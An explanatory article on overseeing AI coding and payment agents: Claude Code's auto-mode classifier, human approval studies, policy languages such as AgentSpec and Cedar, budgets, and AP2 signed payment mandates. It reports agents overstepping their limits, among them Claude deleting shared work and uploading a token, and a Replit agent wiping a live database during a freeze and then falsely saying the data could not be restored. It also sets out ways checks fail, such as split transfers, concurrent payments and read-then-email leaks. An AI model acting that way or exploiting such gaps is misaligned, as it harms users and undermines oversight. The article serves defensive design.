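The service, Claude Code, writes software on the user's own computer. It edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from starting a test to deleting a database. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that by default the service asked for approval before "every file write and bash command" (bash is a common program for running shell commands), so each of these actions was approved individually in advance.

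Some of those actions needed a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company in which Claude deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each time, Claude went further than the user wanted while trying to finish the task.

But users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts. Those who tired of them could run Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to set up, or switch the prompts off altogether. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's current documentation,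 *Permission modes*, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with prompts, and any user can switch back to them.

### One command, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. Claude lists the branches on the server, picks 14 with old-looking names and prepares a command to delete them.

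1. Fixed rules come first. The developer or the employer can write rules that allow certain commands, forbid them or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores rules that allow almost any code to run. In this case no rule matches.
2. Claude Code automatically approves most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder. Claude could list the branches under this step, but it cannot delete them.
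3. The command goes to the classifier along with the developer's messages and Claude's earlier commands. Claude Code leaves out Claude's own explanations, because a persuasive one might sway the verdict. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first has flagged. The developer never mentioned the shared server and the deletion is hard to undo, so the classifier blocks it.
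4. Claude receives the reason for the block, usually the name of a rule, and looks for a safer route. It might delete only the old branches on the developer's computer, or show the developer the 14 names and ask.
5. The developer can clear this block, but only by being specific. "You can delete branches" is too vague. "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server" names the action and what makes it dangerous, and it covers only that deletion.
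6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. When the developer approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic accepted that adding the second stage would let through more actions in which Claude overstepped, in return for far fewer interruptions. In its tests in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of those in which Claude had overstepped. With the second stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent.

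At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks. A session that reaches the limit is therefore probably unusual, though not necessarily dangerous. According to *Permission modes*, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

The return to prompts is a form of escalation, and it requires someone to be there to answer them. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Now Claude Code refuses the action and the run normally continues. Even a developer who is present may have been doing something else for hours, which is a milder version of the surveyor's problem on the M4.

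### Actions the classifier should never approve

A clear instruction from the user overrides most blocks. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* calls these "soft" blocks, as opposed to "hard" blocks, which no instruction or exception can override. The built-in hard block covers data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard blocks.

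The check places only a soft block on force pushes, which overwrite a project's shared history. A user can authorise one by asking to force-push a particular branch, but a request to "clean up the repo" is not enough.

"Never" describes how the hard blocks are designed, not a measured result. Each hard block is a sentence in ordinary language that a model has to interpret. In March, before Anthropic announced the hard blocks, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration. For a firmer limit, companies can use a fixed rule that forbids a command. Claude Code applies such rules before it consults the classifier, and neither the classifier nor the user's instructions can override them. These rules are outside enforcement in the strict sense, but they cover only what someone thought to write down.

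### How users answered the prompts

By August, users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, but they rejected 39 per cent of the plans in which Claude described the changes it proposed to make. Many also avoided the prompts. As of June, 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that bypasses checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with checks bypassed.

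The two rates are consistent with Anthropic's view that people think about plans but approve commands with little thought, but they can't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands a careful person would have refused. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Users ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it, and they may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent rejection rate doesn't show how many plans were dangerous.

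The case for auto mode is simpler for the quarter of sessions in which users bypassed checks. These users had turned off approval prompts, so the alternative to the classifier was almost no check at all.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know the study was about permission prompts.

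Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful. The vendor then tested the classifier on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also counted the dangerous commands that only the testers or only the classifier caught, and the rest of this table is derived from those counts.

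| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers did worse on the commands that the classifier allowed, where their help would have been useful. They refused 5 per cent of these, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. Approval prompts that people click through out of habit are therefore a poor backup to the classifier as well as a poor first check.

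The experiment also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest.

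Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even at the start. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. They also had less information than the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who saw more than a score. Cutting the number of prompts might bring reviewers back to catching 17 per cent of dangerous commands, which is still very low.

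The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed someone's files. Developers who could lose a month of work might read more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent from March suggests that this classifier did not block everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and from the work of Anthropic's own staff.

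The gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it in the situation tested, where an obviously dangerous command appeared among dozens of routine prompts. But the comparison is with people who approve prompts out of habit, and it does not cover an engineer who approves one change to a live database each week, has an hour to examine it and must repair any damage. Anthropic made the same distinction in March, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on).

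### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 on the severity scale of 0 to 10.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity that Anthropic tested.

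Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own projects, but the selection of sessions could distort it in two ways. First, the safety systems may flag one kind of session more often than the other. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, because automatic sessions run longer and contain more actions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates.

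The other is that auto mode was still optional, and some users switched to manual approval for risky work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems. Such sessions have more opportunity for severe harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But there is also a gap at low severities, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

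### Results on attacks and ambiguous requests

Two outside groups each worked with Anthropic to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

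In Trajectory Labs' test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the success rate averaged only 0.09 per cent even with the checks bypassed. Automated review had a clearer effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding service, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with its own automated review switched on.

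Auto mode did much worse in independent tests where instructions were unclear but no attacker was involved. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) used 128 requests for routine technical work, such as deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items Claude could act on, how far the effects could reach or how risky the action was. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the same tasks to test a newer version of Claude Code and two competitors, Codex and Qwen Code.

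| Test | Actions that should have been blocked but were approved | Actions that should have been approved but were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March, on actions from real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, April, Claude Code | 81.0% | 31.9% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Yang and colleagues, November, Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Yang and colleagues, November, Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
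| Yang and colleagues, November, Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's own figure to the type of task and see no contradiction. They made their requests deliberately ambiguous, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. Anthropic's 17 per cent is also uncertain, because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

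The fall from 81 to 54 per cent is weak evidence of improvement, because the two teams judged different sets of actions and the November figure is based on 24 actions. The classifier's verdicts also varied when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, with 10 approved in one round and 16 in another. In the original runs, none of the three products blocked a significantly larger share of forbidden actions than of permitted ones.

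However, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the service had read. In one case, a user asked Claude to delete old files from a series of experiments. The answer key allowed Claude to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's classifier approved 2 of the 24 forbidden actions instead of 16, and its false blocks fell from 42 to 2 per cent. When the three services repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. The added limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

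The developer who asked for a clean-up of old branches knows whether that included colleagues' branches, while the classifier can use only what the developer wrote. The experiment with paid testers could not show this advantage of human judgment. Developers could give the classifier much of this knowledge by writing one more sentence at the start, which takes less effort than answering dozens of prompts.

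### Approving plans instead of single actions

Besides people's inattention, another reason for automated review is the amount of work that agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Few companies use AI this heavily, but any that do will have to choose which output people read.

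The customers in Vorwerck's article used auto mode for some work but kept prior approval for actions that affect other people or are hard to undo. Kunsman's reason was that "you're still responsible for what happens". Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from satisfied customers and contain no information about error rates.

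Users can also exercise judgement by reviewing a plan. In plan mode, Claude reads the project and writes a proposed plan, and normally cannot edit the program until the user approves it. The user can ask for changes, approve the plan and check each edit, or approve it and let auto mode take over. The last option replaces dozens of decisions with one about what the work is for and what it should leave alone, which the user knows best.

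A user can approve a sensible plan that Claude then carries out wrongly. If the plan is to "remove branches that nobody has used for a year", Claude may still put a colleague's active branch on the list. The user would not see that mistake in the plan, so the classifier or a later prompt has to catch it. The classifier, however, cannot warn the user that the whole project is a bad idea.

Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions also does not guarantee that they will judge independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and, unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per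 cent expected by chance.

The analysts had not simply stopped paying attention, since most remembered their decisions accurately. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the trial does not show that analysts would have accepted a dangerous recommendation.

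The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is hard to interpret. A user may send a plan back three times over page layout and never question the choice of database, because Claude presented only one. Users who write down their limits and preferences before they read the plan have something to compare it with.

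## Writing limits as rules that software enforces

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the app was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

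The agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore them, but he recovered the data himself. The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The set-up explains more, because Replit's apps used a single database for testing and live data, the agent could write to it, and the freeze existed only as text in a conversation.

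Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot modify the database itself, so an agent that ignores an instruction can no longer repeat the deletion directly. It can still affect live data indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one when the user publishes the app. If the agent has removed a column, publishing can delete the customer data in it. Replit flags such changes and waits for approval, but this protects the data only if the user reads the warning.

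An instruction makes a model less likely to try something, but software outside the model determines what happens if it tries anyway. Replit's remedy withholds a permission in every case. A company that wants its agent to pay small bills but not large ones needs rules that take the amount into account.

### A rule for a payments agent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as a transfer that is about to happen, a set of conditions, and an enforcement action. Software intercepts what the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the trigger occurs and every condition is true, the software carries out the enforcement action, which can be to ask a person, end the task, run a substitute action, or make the model reconsider. The last option returns the decision to the model, so it does not enforce a limit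 from outside the model.

Suppose a small firm wants its agent to pay known suppliers less than £500 unaided, to ask the bookkeeper about larger sums, and never to pay strangers. In AgentSpec's form, with invented names for the conditions, this policy takes two rules:

```
rule @refuse_unknown_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_known_payee
enforce stop
end

rule @ask_about_large_transfer
trigger Transfer
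check is_known_payee
      amount_at_least(500)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". One morning the agent proposes three transfers:

1. £120 to the window cleaner, who is on the list. Neither rule applies, so the payment goes out.
2. £2,400 to the landlord, also on the list. The second rule applies, and the agent waits for the bookkeeper's answer.
3. £45 to an account whose details arrived by email that morning. The first rule ends the task, however small the sum. Any other bills the agent had yet to pay in that session have to wait too.

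The rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how someone programs `is_known_payee`. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who often sends money to a son called Bob and may later meet another Bob. A check on names would allow payments to both. The firm should compare account numbers with a list that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise, a misleading email could get the agent to add the other Bob to the list and then pay him.

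### Tests of AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues tested the language in three domains, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1, which was a leading model at the time but has long since been surpassed.

| Domain | Without rules | Hand-written rules | Rules by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | The agent tried to run code for 422 of 750 risky requests | Flagged 333 of the 422 | Caught 87% of risky code |
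| Household robot tasks | The agent completed 0 to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard | The agent completed none | Caught 71% of unsafe cases |
| Driving | The car broke a traffic rule or got stuck in 8 scenarios | Prevented all 8 | Prevented 5 of 8 |

The paper's headline detection rate for code is over 90 per cent, but its counts support this only if two categories are excluded. In those categories, the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel flaws, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The rules flagged only 3 of these 25 programs.

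A flagged program could also still run if a person approved it. In the test, that person was one of the researchers, who examined each case carefully and released 58 harmless programs. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so they would probably have let through many of the other flagged programs. A rule can guarantee that the agent asks for approval, but the protection still depends on how well the person judges each request.

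The robot's rules worked without human involvement. One of them ends the task if the robot is about to pour liquid on anything outside a list of suitable objects, so it can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. The rules slightly reduced success on safe tasks, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The code test included no safe tasks, so the effect of its rules on ordinary programming is unknown. In both domains, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results apply to dangers that someone has already described.

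Checking the rules took under 3 milliseconds, compared with average running times of about 25 seconds for the coding agent and 10 seconds for the robot. This excludes time spent waiting for a person.

Some of the rules that o1 wrote were too narrow. Given examples of sensitive system files, it wrote rules that protected those files but missed similar ones. Other rules were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether. For driving, o1's rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance. For the robot, about 96 per cent of the actions that o1's rules stopped were unsafe. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same figure as the share of unsafe cases caught, which contradicts the 71 per cent.

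### Refusing by default

AgentSpec lets an action proceed unless a rule catches it. If the firm's bank adds a tool for closing accounts, the payments agent can use it until someone writes a rule against it. Software that applies Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), instead refuses every request that no rule permits. It also refuses any request that matches a prohibition, however many rules permit it and whatever order the rules are in.

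In slightly simplified Cedar, where "principal" means whoever makes the request, the firm might write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Transfer", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Transfer", resource)
unless { resource.isKnownPayee };
```

Cedar allows the payment to the window cleaner and denies the one to the stranger. It also denies the £2,400 payment to the landlord and an attempt to close the account, because no rule permits either. The attempt to close the account is denied even though nobody thought of it when writing the rules. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so asking the bookkeeper requires a separate approval step whose result a rule can check.

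This version can allow a payment that it should block. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the software ignores any rule that produces an error, which is safe for a permission but may not be for a prohibition. If the stranger's record has no entry for `isKnownPayee`, the second rule fails and the first allows the £45 payment. Cedar's validator can catch many such mistakes beforehand by comparing the rules with a declared list of data fields. The firm could also avoid the problem by putting both conditions in the permission.

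### What a proof about a policy covers

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. The original paper, *Cedar* (2024), explains that the language's designers accepted these restrictions so that software could translate any policy exactly into a logical formula. A solver can then check every possible request instead of a sample. The firm could ask whether any request could pay an account that is not on its list. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a "no" holds for every possible request, and a "yes" means that at least one such request exists. AWS has a computer-checked proof that the translation is correct.

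The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a retailer's agent may give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone then changes the exception so that it covers limited editions only in orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount, and the analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive. A person reading the change could easily miss this, because an extra condition looks like a tightening.

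Such a proof covers only the rules as written. It cannot show that £500 is a sensible ceiling, that the list of payees is right, or that the data the rules rely on is true. In the retailer's full policy, the customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order size comes from the model's own request. An agent that writes 50 when the customer wants 5 satisfies the rule, so the discount tool itself has to check the order. A policy also controls only the requests that pass through the software enforcing it. Even a flawless Cedar policy would not have protected Lemkin's records if the agent had kept its direct connection to the database.

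### Cedar rules for agents in 2026

AWS made Cedar rules for agents generally available on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the rules, and hides any tool that they would always refuse. Staff can describe a limit in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Cedar. Automated analysis then looks for rules that can never apply or that permit everything. It would reject a rule for customers who are both "gold" and "platinum", but would not catch a limit set at £5,000 when the manager meant £500.

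Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, evaluated a similar translation on agents that work with medical records. They started from an 88-rule safety policy that another research team had written for a benchmark. That team had programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate the policy into Cedar, with automatic checks and a second model as critic. They also added some rules transcribed from the other team's software, then replayed recorded runs to see which ones the rules would have blocked.

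The Cedar rules covered more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. Even in runs where the hand-coded rules had removed every violation within their scope, the Cedar rules blocked 56 per cent of ordinary tasks and 86 per cent of tasks designed to provoke violations. Most of the runs they didn't block had only read information. Across the three versions of the agent, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that tried to write to a record and all 99 of the adversarial runs that did, so a single rule against writing anything would have scored about as well.

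Many of those refusals may have been correct under the policy. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before it writes. In live use, an agent could ask for confirmation and try again after a refusal, which a replay cannot show. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not usefulness, so their study does not show whether a hospital could work with these rules.

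### Budgets

Some limits apply to a total rather than to individual actions. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the case of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill, although a check on each message would have found nothing wrong.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a "contract" that lists its inputs, expected output, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, criteria for success and conditions for stopping. Resources can include money, computing time, web searches and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The agent has to stop when any one of these runs out. The contract is a specification, not an agreement. Ye and Tan point out that penalties are useless against an agent that exists for a single task, so software halts it instead.

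An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget. With a total budget *B*, a reserve *R*, and a weight *w* for each sub-agent's estimated workload, each sub-agent gets:

*w* / (sum of all weights) × (*B* − *R*)

Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10 to 15 per cent of the budget in reserve. For example, if a firm allows £100 of computing for a market report, the lead agent could keep £10 and split the other £90 among three sub-agents.

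| Sub-agent | Weight | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3 | £45 | £33 |
| Analyst | 2 | £30 | £38 |
| Writer | 1 | £15 | £15 |

The researcher finishes first and returns £12, which brings the shared pool to £22. The analyst needs £8 more than its budget and gets it from the pool. The report costs £86, and the sub-agents together could never have received more than £100.

They could still have spent more, because software usually measures the cost of a model call only after the call ends. If the writer has £1 left and starts a call that costs £4, it overspends by £3 before anything can stop it. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the software halted it. That overrun of 16,000 tokens was larger than a 15 per cent reserve on the experiment's total of 100,000. Ye and Tan report no violations of the overall budget in 50 trials,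 but this refers to the amounts allocated, not the amounts used. An operator can reduce overruns by capping the length of each reply. Limits on payments can be exact, since the amount of a transfer is fixed before it happens.

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pair solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Besides having a token budget, the limited agents were allowed only three rounds of revision instead of six and saw a running total of their token use. The experiment therefore supports the limits as a package but cannot show how much the budget contributed.

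### Harmful sequences and blocked work

Rules that apply to one action at a time can fail to prevent harm caused by several actions together. If the payments agent splits the landlord's £2,400 into six transfers of £400, the rules allow every one. An agent may also be allowed both to read a confidential file and to email outsiders, which lets it leak the file by reading it and then emailing the contents. A budget would help with the split payments but not with the leak.

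Critics can also object that rules block useful work, such as the robot's lost tasks and the refused medical entries. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may disable the protection entirely if it makes their agents much less useful. Users of Claude Code did something similar when they bypassed approval prompts.

AWS partly addressed the problem of sequences in the summer of 2026 by releasing Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. The firm could cap unapproved transfers at £1,000 a day, so the third £400 payment would fail. Rules can also require an earlier event. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the past hour. A similar rule would let the landlord's £2,400 through once the bookkeeper had agreed to it. The rule checks only that the approval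 tool returned "approved", so the firm has to make sure that a person gives the approval.

These rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all $6,000 go out, because the total is still zero at each check. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests instead, makes the third transfer fail.

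The history also covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses when a session begins. If the firm's system opens a new session for every invoice, the daily cap never takes effect. No rule can look back more than 24 hours, so a monthly limit has to be set elsewhere, such as with the bank or in a signed purchase authority. Cedar's formal analysis cannot handle rules about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The firm therefore has no proofs for these rules, which are the hardest to check by eye.

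Operators can reduce blocked work by testing rules first. AWS's service has a mode that records what a rule would have decided without enforcing it. After two weeks, the firm might find that its rules would have blocked payments to 30 legitimate suppliers, and add them to the list before the agent's payments start to fail. The log is less helpful for finding harmful payments that the rules allow, because they look like the other permitted payments.

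Fixed rules don't cover cases their writers did not foresee. A £450 payment to a known supplier for goods that never arrived would satisfy every rule in this section. A classifier that reads the correspondence might detect the problem, though it would also make mistakes. A payments firm could apply its fixed rules first and a classifier second, as Claude Code does, so that a mistake by the classifier could not send money to an account that isn't on the approved list.

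## Signed authority for purchases made by AI agents

Spending rules like those in the previous section run on the buyer's side, so a shop that receives an order from an AI agent cannot tell whether the agent has followed them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, puts the buyer's limits into signed documents that the shop and the payment companies check before money moves.

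In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. Google said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the move would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. It also released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the buyer is away. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is turning AP2 into a standard. Both companies earn fees on card payments, so they gain if agents buy more.

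### What a mandate is

A mandate is a signed, tamper-evident record of what someone authorised. The signer creates the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be closed, authorising one finished basket, or open, setting limits within which the agent may choose a basket later.

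AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company can play several of them:

- the shopping agent
- the merchant
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the buyer's payment details
- the merchant's payment processor
- the "trusted surface", a screen on which the buyer reads and approves a mandate

The trusted surface may not use a language model, and deterministic software has to make every check on a mandate, so this is a form of outside enforcement. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the designers treat every agent as a possible attacker because they assume nobody can yet prevent prompt injection.

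### A purchase with the buyer present

Suppose a runner asks her agent to find shoes in size 42 for up to €120, and keeps her phone in her hand.

1. The agent finds a pair and fills a basket at an online shop.
2. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the shoes, the size, the total price of €112 and the terms for returns. Its signature signals that it will fulfil the order.
3. The agent drafts two closed mandates. Both include a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
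4. The trusted surface shows the runner what she is about to buy. She approves with her fingerprint, and it signs both mandates with her key.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and signs a payment receipt. The shop signs a receipt for the order.

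This is prior approval. In the opening section's terms, the shop commits to supplying the shoes for €112, and the runner makes a counter-commitment to pay for them. Because the hash ties her payment to this basket, a thief who stole the payment mandate could not use it to buy a television.

### A purchase with the buyer away

If the runner wants the agent to wait for a good price, she first signs two open mandates. These contain her limits, an expiry time and the agent's public key, which prevents any other agent from using them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the job.

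When the agent finds a suitable basket, the shop signs the checkout as before. The agent then signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop checks the basket against the limits in the checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against those in the payment mandate. In this case, the buyer conditionally commits to pay before the shop signs its offer.

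| Party | Signs if the buyer is present | Signs if the buyer is away |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Closed mandates for one basket | Open mandates with limits |
| Shop | The checkout, then an order receipt | The same |
| Agent | Nothing | Closed mandates for the basket it chose |
| Credential provider | Only an error receipt, if it refuses | The same |
| Payment processor | A payment receipt | The same |

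Under AP2, buyers can sign a mandate with their own key. The company that provides the agent can also sign with its key after showing the buyer the mandate. This is simpler to set up, but the shop has to trust that the company asked for the buyer's approval.

### Shoes for up to €120 before Friday

On Monday the runner signs open mandates for one pair of shoes. The agent may buy either of two models in size 42, from either of two shops, for at most €120, and must pay before Friday. AP2 has no built-in limit for size, so the mandate lists the product codes of the two models in size 42.

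| Offer during the week | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Listed shop and model, €112 including delivery | Buy |
| Listed shop and model, €118 plus €6 delivery | Ask for new authority, because the total is €124 |
| Listed shop, same model in size 43, €95 | Ask for new authority, because the code is not on the list |
| Unlisted shop, listed model, €89 | Ask for new authority |
| Listed shop and model, €105, no returns | Buy, because no limit covers returns |
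| Listed shop and model, €109, arriving next Monday | Buy, because the date limit covers payment and not delivery |

The last offer is a problem if she needs the shoes for a race on Saturday. AP2 lets developers define further limits, such as a delivery date, but the shop's software may not recognise them. If it doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as failed, and can escalate by sending the basket back to the runner for direct approval. A shop can also escalate by asking her to confirm if it is unsure that it can supply what she wants.

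The checks have weaknesses. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee, but AP2 leaves checking the items to the shop, which profits from the sale. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price ceiling in cents, but its example is 100.50. If an agent writes 12000 to mean €120 and the credential provider's software reads it as euros, the ceiling becomes €12,000.

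An agent could also use one mandate twice. AP2 forbids it to try a second shop until the first has refused, but a hijacked agent might order from both at once. Each shop would receive a valid mandate for one pair, and the runner would pay €221 (€112 plus €109). The credential provider may reject the second payment but does not have to. The agent's provider can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key in ordinary software that blocks a second signature.

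### What remains in a dispute

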